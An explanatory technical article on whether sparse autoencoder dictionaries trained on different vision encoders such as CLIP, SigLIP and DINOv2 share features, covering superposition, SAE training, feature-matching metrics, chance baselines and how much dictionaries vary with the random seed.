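# Shared and universal features in the sparse dictionaries of different vision models

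## Vision encoders, sparse dictionaries and the question of shared features

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that other programs can use to classify the image, search for it or describe it. Widely used examples are CLIP from OpenAI, SigLIP from Google DeepMind and DINOv2 from Meta. The numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell from the 212th entry what the network has detected in a picture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. They call each direction a feature and the whole set a dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) shows features for the colour yellow, bolts and the faces of dogs.

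CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from different data with different training objectives. If their sparse dictionaries contain the same features, those features probably reflect the visual world, or at least the pictures people put on the web, more than any one training method. Such overlap would be relevant to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that large models approach one common representation of the world however they are trained.

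### From patches to tokens

Most current encoders are vision transformers, or ViTs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by applying the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to pieces of an image as if they were words.

The network first cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed width d, the patch's token. The map is the same for every patch and does not encode the patch's position, so the network adds a learned position vector to each token. It also starts the sequence with an extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch and comes to summarise the image.

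The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a self-attention step lets every token take in information from all the others, and a small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector. ViT-Base has 12 layers and tokens of width 768; ViT-Large has 24 layers and tokens of width 1,024.

By the last layers, a patch token reflects much more than its own 256 pixels. A token over a patch of brown fur may also encode that the fur belongs to a dog lying on a sofa. Researchers can train an SAE on tokens from any layer, and their choices differ. Thasarathan and colleagues use patch tokens from the final layer, whereas *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses class tokens. A class token covers a whole image, so a dictionary trained on class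 tokens is less likely to contain features for a corner or a patch of sky.

### What the encoders learn from

The first ViTs learned from labels. A small output network took the class token and predicted the image's category, and training adjusted all the weights to make the right category more probable. This objective does not directly reward the model for representing anything the labels omit, such as camera angle. ImageNet, the smallest dataset that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for this training, has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

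CLIP learned from captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced it, describes 400 million pairs of an image and a text from the web. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item, scaled to length 1, so that the product xᵢ·yⱼ of image vector i and text vector j is the cosine of the angle between them. For each image in a batch, the loss is

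−log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ],

where t is a learned scale. The fraction is a softmax: it turns the scores of all the texts in the batch into probabilities that sum to 1, and the loss falls as the true caption takes a larger share. A mirrored term asks which image goes with each text, and training uses the average of the two. With CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, every image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

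SigLIP keeps the paired data and changes the loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every combination of image and text as a yes-or-no problem of its own. For n pairs the loss is

−(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( sᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + β) ),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid function, sᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and β is a learned bias. The bias starts at −10 because nearly all combinations are wrong. At that setting an image and a text with a cosine of 0 get a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, not far from the true rate in a large batch. The sigmoid loss did clearly better than softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closed as batches grew. The change is a modest one from the point of view of shared features. Both encoders learn whatever helps to tell captions apart, so agreement between CLIP and SigLIP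 is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between either of them and a model that has never seen text.

DINOv2 is such a model. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million images without captions or labels, partly because they considered a caption only an approximation of what an image contains. The method, self-distillation, uses two copies of the network. The student learns by ordinary training, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The two copies receive different crops of the same image, and each turns its class token into a probability distribution over a set of categories with no assigned meaning. The loss is −Σ pₜ log pₛ, where pₜ is the teacher's distribution and pₛ is the student's, and it is low when the two match. A second loss of the same form applies to individual patches. Training hides some patches from the student,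 which has to match the teacher's output at those places using the surrounding patches. Oquab and colleagues trained only their largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, fully in this way and distilled the smaller versions from it.

These training recipes overlap in both data and objectives. Oquab and colleagues assembled DINOv2's 142 million training images by searching a web collection for pictures similar to those in several curated datasets, including ImageNet. A supervised ViT and DINOv2 may therefore share a feature for dog faces because both were trained on many ImageNet-like pictures of dogs. Newer encoders also combine objectives. *SigLIP 2* (2025) adds caption writing to the sigmoid loss and, for the last 20% of training, self-distillation and masked prediction in the style of DINO. Any features that match between SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 thus come from models whose training partly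 overlaps.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Comparing two encoders neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. They call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, since activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours, but this does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular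 directions grows exponentially with n. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features; *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes this to the pigeonhole principle.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network that compressed five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

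Researchers disagree about whether superposition occurs in real networks. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, where earlier work had found almost none. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report similar evidence from language models, where a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

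If these results extend to vision transformers, the case for SAEs on neurons becomes weaker. However, the SAEs relevant here are mostly applied to the tokens that pass from layer to layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of that space are generally not special, because one could rotate every token, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a network that behaves identically with different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect the 212th entry of a CLIP token to mean anything by itself, let alone to correspond to the 212th entry of a DINOv2 token. The tokens have to be decomposed into meaningful directions before features can be compared across models.

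### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for those directions by trying to compress and rebuild tokens. Let a be one token, with d numbers. The SAE computes a code

z = TopK(W(a − b)),

where W is a learned matrix that produces one score for each of m features, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero. It then rebuilds the token as â = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ, where dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j. For a whole set of tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix A, this becomes Z = TopK(W(A − b)) and Â = ZD, and the rows of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the squared error ‖A − ZD‖² small. (Thasarathan and colleagues minimise the same quantity without the square.) The dictionary is normally larger than the width of the token. Theirs has 6,144 features, eight times the width of a ViT-Base token.

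Suppose a patch showing striped fur has the token a = (3, 4, 0), and the dictionary has four features: fur (1, 0, 0), stripes (0, 1, 0), sky (0, 0, 1) and grass (−0.6, 0, 0.8). If b is zero and W scores each feature by its dot product with the token, the scores are 3, 4, 0 and −1.8. With K = 2, the code is (3, 4, 0, 0), and the reconstruction, 3 × fur + 4 × stripes, equals the token.

A different dictionary might contain the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which we could call "tiger coat". Five times that direction also gives (3, 4, 0). Both dictionaries reconstruct the token exactly, so this token alone gives no reason to prefer either. Across many tokens, which is better depends on how often fur and stripes occur separately, and training can produce either dictionary.

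An older variant replaces TopK by a penalty. In the form that Olson and colleagues give, the code is z = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The last term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients times a constant λ, and it pushes small coefficients to zero. In the example, the penalty is 7λ for fur and stripes but only 5λ for tiger coat, so it favours the single combined feature. TopK sets the number of active features directly, while λ influences it only indirectly. Whoever trains an SAE with TopK has to choose both K and the size of the dictionary. Olson and colleagues tried values of K from 4 to 256 and dictionaries of 8, 16 and 32 times the token's width.

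The usual measure of reconstruction is

R² = 1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²,

where Ā replaces every token by the average token. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Had the token above been (3, 4, 1), the same two features would have missed the last entry, for a squared error of 1; if the average token were zero, R² would be 1 − 1/26, or about 0.96. On real encoders Thasarathan and colleagues report about 0.8 for SAEs trained on DINOv2 alone, and about 0.7 for SigLIP and for a supervised ViT. A fifth or more of the variance thus lies outside these dictionaries, and a comparison of features leaves it out.

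### Two kinds of agreement

The question of whether vision models share features contains two questions that need separate experiments. The first is whether two SAEs trained on the same encoder learn similar features when they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The second is whether SAEs trained on different encoders learn similar features.

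Agreement between dictionaries matters because a feature found in only one may be an artifact of that training run rather than a property of the encoder. The feature is less likely to be due to chance if it also appears in dictionaries trained with different random seeds, and then in those trained on other encoders.

A feature that looks sensible does not by itself show that the network learned it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

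Any comparison between encoders must first account for how much sparse dictionaries vary with the random seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times with the same data, changing only the seed. When they paired the features of two runs as favourably as possible, the average cosine was about 0.5, where identical dictionaries would score 1. Suppose a dictionary from CLIP and one from DINOv2 agreed at 0.4 on some measure that suits both comparisons. Most of the shortfall could come from the SAEs rather than the encoders, because two runs on DINOv2 alone reach only 0.5. Low agreement between encoders is evidence of a real difference only to the extent that it falls below the agreement between seeds.

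## How features from two dictionaries are compared

The features in a dictionary have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's features, along with their weights, doesn't change the function it computes. Feature 212 of one run therefore has no particular relation to feature 212 of another. Comparing two dictionaries requires a measure of how similar two features are and a rule for pairing them, and both choices affect the result.

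### Directions, activity and effects

Two features can be similar in the direction they add to a token, in the images and patches that activate them, or in how removing them changes the network's output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each kind of similarity, for SAEs trained on the same layer of one model.

The decoder cosine, d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖), measures how similar two directions d and d′ are. SAEs usually keep their directions at length 1, so this is the dot product. In the earlier example of striped fur, the "tiger coat" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a decoder cosine of 0.6 with fur, (1, 0, 0), and 0.8 with stripes, (0, 1, 0). The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the two dictionaries and no images.

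Comparing activity does need images. If h and h′ are the coefficients of the two features on the same tokens, the activation cosine is

Σ h h′ / √(Σ h² · Σ h′²),

with the sums running over tokens. It is 1 when one list of coefficients is a multiple of the other and 0 when the features are never active together.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the decoder cosine and the activation cosine don't constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct every token perfectly. Suppose one dictionary has a fur feature active only on dogs, and the other has a fur feature with the same direction active only on cats. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their activation cosine is 0. Conversely, if fur and stripes always occurred together and equally strongly, the fur feature of one dictionary and the stripes feature of the other would have perpendicular directions but identical activations. Such extremes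 seem to be uncommon. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an online post about the language model GPT-2, reports a high correlation between the two measures for similar features, and uses the decoder cosine because it takes less computation.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines both cosines in a single error for vision encoders. The error is the squared difference between what the two features add to the tokens, divided by the squared size of what the first one adds, and it equals

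1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation cosine and r is the ratio of the two features' overall strengths. With r = 1 and both cosines at 0.9, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38. Two cosines that look high separately can thus leave a considerable mismatch.

Comparing features' effects gives the most direct evidence but takes the most compute, because it requires removing each feature and rerunning the rest of the network. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the later layers acted as one fixed linear map, the similarity of two features' effects would equal the cosine between their activations times the cosine between their directions after the map. Features that are rarely active together could then never have similar effects, even if their directions were closely aligned. Real encoders are not linear, so Li measured the effects in DINOv2 and SigLIP directly by removing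 matched features.

### Pairing the features

The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Averaging the resulting cosines gives the mean maximum cosine,

(1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where a₁ to aₘ are the features of the first dictionary and the bⱼ are those of the second. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this score to a 2022 report, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial data. Nothing in the rule stops several features from choosing the same neighbour.

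Hungarian matching forbids that. It gives every feature exactly one partner, and among all such pairings it finds the one with the highest total similarity:

(1/m) max over π of Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i)),

where π is a one-to-one assignment. The name comes from the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment without trying all of them.

Take two dictionaries of two features each, with these decoder cosines:

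| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.1 |

The nearest neighbour of both a₁ and a₂ is b₁, so the mean maximum cosine is (0.9 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875, and b₂ does not contribute to it. Hungarian matching allows two assignments. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a mean cosine of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives (0.8 + 0.85)/2 = 0.825, so the second assignment is selected, even though it does not pair a₁ with its nearest neighbour.

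The mean maximum cosine also depends on which dictionary the matching starts from. Starting from b, the closest match for both b₁ and b₂ is a₁, and the score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 instead of 0.875. The asymmetry can be much larger when the dictionaries differ in size, since every feature in a small dictionary may have a close match in a large one while most of the large one's features have none in the small one.

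For SAEs trained on the same layer, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching usually matters little. Paulo and Belrose found that most features got the same cosine under both rules, because Hungarian matching had mostly paired them with their nearest neighbours. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) matched features by nearest neighbour and found a 97.8% overlap with the features matched by the Hungarian method. Both groups worked with language models, but the procedure is not specific to text.

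Several published scores are variants of these two. The stability score of Fel and colleagues is the average decoder cosine after Hungarian matching. Brzozowski and Chung report a distance, 1 minus that average, so the 0.825 above would become 0.175. *Position* (Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, as a standard measure of consistency between runs.

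### What an average of 0.5 means

Fel and colleagues took their score of about 0.5 on DINOv2 to mean that, to a first approximation, half the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. Half the pairs would then have a cosine of 1 and the other half a cosine of 0. The average would also be 0.5 if every pair had a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, in which case no feature would have recurred in any ordinary sense.

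The second case is geometrically possible. Let one dictionary contain the four axes of a four-dimensional space, and let the other contain

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

These are also perpendicular directions of length 1. Every cosine between the two dictionaries is ½ or −½, so the best assignment gives exactly 0.5 for all four pairs, even though both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale in GPT-2. Features that did not reappear individually in other runs lay in a subspace that did reappear, so the runs had partly found different axes for the same subspace.

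Separating these cases requires the whole distribution of cosines. In the language models that Paulo and Belrose studied, it had two peaks, one of closely matched features and one of "orphans" paired with barely related features. They therefore counted shared features instead of averaging cosines. They matched features once by decoder direction and once by the encoder weights that determine when a feature is active, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. A threshold works well when few pairs lie near it. If all pairs had a cosine of 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 would give 0% shared and a threshold of 0.45 would give 100%.

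Comparing two runs doesn't show whether the same features recur in every run. If any two runs share 75% of their features, the same 75% may recur every time, or each feature may have a 75% chance of appearing in any given run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each feature of one of them, counted the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between, which is much closer to the first possibility.

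### From one encoder to two

None of these cosines between directions can be used to compare CLIP with DINOv2. If one encoder's tokens have width 768 and the other's have width 1,024, the dot product is undefined. Equal widths do not solve the problem, because the axes are arbitrary. A rotation that leaves DINOv2's behaviour unchanged could turn the decoder direction of its fur feature by 90 degrees, and the cosine between the new and original directions would then be 0.

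Different encoders can be given the same images, so each feature can be written as a list of its coefficients on a fixed set of images. These lists have the same length however wide the tokens are. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models in this way using 22,248 photographs of objects. They described each model by 50 nonnegative dimensions instead of a large sparse dictionary, but the matching problem is the same.

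Lists with one entry per patch are more informative than lists with one entry per image, but they require the two models' patches to line up. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the DINOv2 model that Li used has a 16 by 16 grid of patches, while SigLIP has a 14 by 14 grid. One solution is to enlarge the smaller activation map by interpolation, as *Caption-Driven Explainability* (2025) does before correlating the maps of an image classifier with those of CLIP. A coarser solution is to keep only each feature's average or maximum activation over the image. This discards location, so a feature for cows may look the same as a feature for grass if most of the cows in the image set are standing on grass.

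Two measures are common for such lists. The correlation of u and v is

Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (vᵢ − v̄)² ),

where ū and v̄ are the averages. It is the activation cosine after subtracting each feature's average. The Jaccard overlap ignores strength altogether: it is the number of images on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. (The firing entropy and co-fire proportion that Thasarathan and colleagues use for dictionaries trained on several encoders at once also rest on activity on shared images.)

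Suppose three features have these coefficients on six images:

| Image | CLIP, dogs | DINOv2, dogs | DINOv2, shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Sheepdog | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Teddy bear | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two dog features have a correlation of 0.93 and an activation cosine of 0.96. DINOv2's coefficients are about twice as large, but neither measure depends on scale. The Jaccard overlap is only 2/4 = 0.5, because the weak responses to the wolf and the teddy bear count as much as the strong ones to real dogs. CLIP's dog feature and the shadow feature have a correlation of −0.29, but their activation cosine is 0.55 and their Jaccard overlap is 3/6 = 0.5, the same as for the two dog features.

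### Agreement by chance

The shadow feature scores well because it is active on so many images. SAE coefficients are never negative, so no image can lower the dot product in an activation cosine, and any two features that are ever active on the same image get a positive score. The more images a feature is active on, the higher it scores with unrelated features. Correlation corrects for this by subtracting each feature's mean activation. With the cosine or the Jaccard overlap, one has to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance.

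Randomly shuffling one feature's coefficients among the images gives a baseline for chance similarity. It preserves how often and how strongly the feature is active but breaks the link to what the images show. In the example, CLIP's dog feature and the shadow feature have an average cosine of 0.62 after shuffling, so the observed 0.55 is slightly below chance. For the two dog features, the shuffled average is 0.41, and only 5 of the 120 possible arrangements reach the observed 0.96. Their Jaccard overlap of 0.5 is much weaker evidence of a match, because six images are too few for that measure and half of all arrangements do at least as well.

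Mahner and colleagues apply the same idea to whole models. They shuffle the images for one of two models and redo the Hungarian matching, repeating this 1,000 times. They redo the matching each time because the best of 50 candidate partners will look fairly similar by chance. For each dimension, they take the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, a, and convert the real score s into (s − a)/(1 − a), setting negative results to 0. If a is 0.2, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.375. The raw scores are squared cosines, so they are lower than the cosines discussed so far. For example, a cosine of 0.7 becomes 0.49.

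They also measured an upper limit by decomposing each model from five random starts and matching the results. The median agreement, after the same correction, was 0.84, so two different models can be expected to score at most about 0.84 with this method.

Cosines between directions also have a chance level. The post *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* found maximum cosines with one peak near 1 and another near 0.3, and the lower group was distributed as expected for random vectors. The chance level depends on the width of the tokens and the size of the dictionary. Among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.14. The chance level also rises if the tokens' average is far from zero, as Brzozowski and Chung found for DINOv2. If orphans had a cosine of 0.14 and shared features a cosine of 1, an average of 0.5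 would mean that 42% of features were shared, not half.

A shuffled baseline does not rule out false matches between features for different things that often appear together. Cows and grass occur together in many photographs, so a cow feature in one dictionary and a grass feature in the other would match better than any shuffled baseline. Telling them apart requires comparing the features patch by patch or using images that contain only one of the two.

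### One feature against several

One-to-one matching assumes that each feature has a single counterpart, which is often false. Suppose DINOv2's dictionary has one feature for dogs, while CLIP's has four, for terriers, hounds, sheepdogs and poodles, which divide the same activity equally. Suvorikova and colleagues show that in such a split, the activation cosine between the whole feature and one part is the square root of that part's share of the total squared activity. Here the cosine is √¼ = 0.5 for each breed, and the Jaccard overlap is 0.25. Hungarian matching pairs the dog feature with one breed feature and the other three with whatever unrelated features remain. At a threshold of 0.7, all five features would count as unmatched, although the four breed features added together reproduce the dog feature exactly.

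With nearest-neighbour matching, all four breed features can match the dog feature, but each still scores 0.5. How often features share a best match depends on the data. When Mahner and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour matching, 43% of dimensions were not the best match for any dimension, while some were matched repeatedly. But the overall scores rose by only 0.012 on average, and the ranking of dimensions stayed almost the same.

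A more thorough remedy is to rebuild a feature from several others. Mahner and colleagues tested this by fitting each dimension of one model with a nonnegative combination of all the dimensions of another. This method would recover the dog feature perfectly. They kept Hungarian matching as their main measure because a good fit does not distinguish between a single true counterpart, a split, and a loose mixture of partly related features. Li limits the mixture to eight features and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error.

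Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another with the lowest total penalty. Each feature starts with a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activity, and the penalty for moving a unit of weight between two features is 2(1 − activation cosine). The result is a table of the fractions of each feature's weight that move to features in the other dictionary, rather than a list of pairs. In the example, a quarter of the dog feature's weight goes to each breed. The method also handles absorption, where a general feature is inactive on some cases because a more specific feature is active on them instead. If one dictionary's dog feature is inactive on Dalmatians because its Dalmatian feature covers them completely, the corresponding fraction of the other dictionary's dog feature moves to the Dalmatian feature.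 These fractions are exact only in idealised cases with a few features. In a full dictionary, thousands of features can receive the same weight, and the version that Suvorikova and colleagues compute deliberately spreads some of it over every possible pair.

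## How much a vision dictionary changes with the random seed

In the experiment that gave a stability of about 0.5 for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues tested SAEs and older dictionary learning methods in the same way. Training made 50 passes through 1.28 million ImageNet images, with over 250 million DINOv2 patch tokens per pass, so the runs are unlikely to have disagreed for lack of training. Altering 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

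These are the scores on DINOv2 for dictionaries of 2,000 features with 90% of the coefficients at zero:

| Method | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with TopK | 0.542 | 0.90 |
| SAE with JumpReLU | 0.539 | 0.90 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 0.84 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.67 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.933 | 0.55 |

JumpReLU sets every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero. The last two methods are forms of nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF). They also approximate the tokens by ZD with no negative coefficients, but they have no encoder network to predict Z. Semi-NMF does not constrain the directions, while Convex-NMF requires each one to be a weighted average of tokens. Different runs of these two methods produce closely matching dictionaries, but they leave a third or more of the variance unexplained, compared with about a tenth for TopK. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off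 on SigLIP, on a supervised ViT and on the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

Part of NMF's advantage may come from features that resemble one another, because almost any pairing scores well when many features point in nearly the same direction. In the Semi-NMF dictionary, a single direction accounts for about 19% of the features' total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK, and the two most similar features have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

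Individual features also differed widely around the TopK average of 0.54. The best-matched pair in two TopK runs had a cosine similarity of 0.993, so at least one feature recurred almost unchanged. But the second most important feature for rabbits in one run had a best match of only 0.58 in another. Brzozowski and Chung got a stability of 0.57 when they trained ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 patches from rabbit pictures, after subtracting the average token.

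### Larger dictionaries agree less

A score near 0.5 is not a fixed property of DINOv2. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 with three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three seeds for each combination. Both encoders have tokens of width 768, and the SAEs saw class and patch tokens from about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures once. The average decoder cosine between TopK runs after Hungarian matching was:

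| Features | CLIP, K = 32 | CLIP, K = 64 | CLIP, K = 128 | DINOv2, K = 32 | DINOv2, K = 64 | DINOv2, K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 12,288 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

TopK averages 0.67 for CLIP and 0.73 for DINOv2 over all nine settings. Two variants of TopK did worse. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more features than others, averaged 0.56 for CLIP and 0.65 for DINOv2. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, averaged 0.37 and 0.50.

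Dictionary size affects stability across seeds more than the choice between CLIP and DINOv2 does. At K = 32, increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features lowers the DINOv2 score from 0.90 to 0.50, while R² stays at 0.96. The extra features therefore add almost nothing to the reconstruction, and most of them differ from run to run. Choi and colleagues also counted the features with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 to their partners in the other two runs. For most kinds of SAE, especially on the vision encoders, this number grew slowly or levelled off as the dictionary grew. An SAE trained on CLIP with an L1 penalty had about 4,000 such features out of 12,288.

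Fel and colleagues' scores only partly fit this pattern. Their dictionary was smaller than any of these, which should have made it more stable. But it had about 200 active features per token (K), and stability in the smallest dictionaries falls as K rises. The two experiments also differed in preprocessing and training length, so the remaining gap has no single obvious cause.

Coefficients are more useful than directions for comparing encoders, because decoder cosines between CLIP and DINOv2 have no meaning. Choi and colleagues measured how strongly the coefficients of paired features correlate between seeds. For TopK with K = 32, the average correlation on DINOv2 was 0.88 with 3,072 features and 0.37 with 12,288. On CLIP it was 0.77 and 0.38. A correlation of 0.35 between CLIP and DINOv2 dictionaries would be close to the agreement between seeds at 12,288 features, but far below it at 3,072.

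Feature directions can agree between seeds far better than coefficients do. MP-SAE is a variant that selects features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. With 12,288 features on DINOv2, it had a decoder cosine of 0.78 between seeds but a coefficient correlation of only 0.31. Its dictionaries contained about 4,600 near-duplicates, which make it easy to match a feature to one with a similar direction in the other run. But an input that activates one copy in the first run may activate a different copy in the second.

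### The disagreement over TopK

Researchers first measured in detail how SAE features vary with the random seed on language models. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They also found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues reported that the L1 SAEs depended more on the seed.

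A seed can control both the initial weights and the order of the training data. According to Brzozowski and Chung, both groups varied the initial weights and kept the data order fixed, so this choice does not explain the conflict. Brzozowski and Chung say the conflict might instead come from a difference in the number of dead features (features that are never active), but they do not try to determine the cause.

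The vision results conflict in the same way, and the number of active features explains much of the conflict. Fel and colleagues found the L1 penalty more stable than TopK, at 0.71 against 0.54, with about 200 active features. In the data of Choi and colleagues, TopK is more stable on average but not in every setting, so a general ranking of the two methods would be misleading. On DINOv2 with about 32 active features, TopK is more stable at every dictionary size, with 0.90 against 0.79 in the smallest. With about 128, the L1 penalty is more stable at every size, though by only 0.02 to 0.04. On CLIP with about 128 active features, the L1 penalty is more stable in the smallest dictionary, at 0.77 against 0.65, and slightly less stable in the larger ones.

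### Frequent and rare features

The features that recur are mostly the ones a dictionary uses often. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an Apple model trained to predict image patches and text in sequence. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each embedding is a single vector for a whole image or caption.

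For the seed test they trained five BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 features on SigLIP 2. The average stability was only 0.16. They then ranked the features of each run by energy, which is a feature's average coefficient over the data:

energyᵢ = average of zᵢ over all embeddings.

The 512 highest-energy features accounted for about 99% of the total energy. When Papadimitriou and colleagues kept only those 512 from each run and matched them again, stability rose to 0.92. They describe this as weighting by energy, but the calculation drops the other 3,584 features instead of giving them small weights.

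Together, the two scores imply that the dropped features had practically no counterparts. If 512 pairs average 0.92 and all 4,096 average 0.16, the other 3,584 average at most about 0.05, which is no higher than unrelated directions would average.

A feature's energy depends on how often and how strongly it is active. Suppose a feature for red objects is active on 30,000 of the 600,000 embeddings and a feature for yaks on 20, both with a coefficient of 0.5. Their energies are 0.025 and about 0.000017, a ratio of 1,500. Leaving out the yak feature barely changes the reconstruction error, so one run may learn it while another uses that dictionary entry for something else. Papadimitriou and colleagues found "yaks" and "valentines day hearts" among the rare features and "red" and "two women" among the frequent ones. They point out that a rare feature may still be meaningful.

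The score of 0.92 is imperfect evidence about vision because the embeddings came from both images and captions. Nearly all the energy belonged to features active on only one of the two, so some of the 512 stable features represent text. The small dataset may also have made the overall score unusually low. It had about 150 embeddings per feature, whereas Choi and colleagues had over 70,000 tokens per feature for their smallest CLIP dictionaries. BatchTopK scored between 0.51 and 0.72 on those dictionaries.

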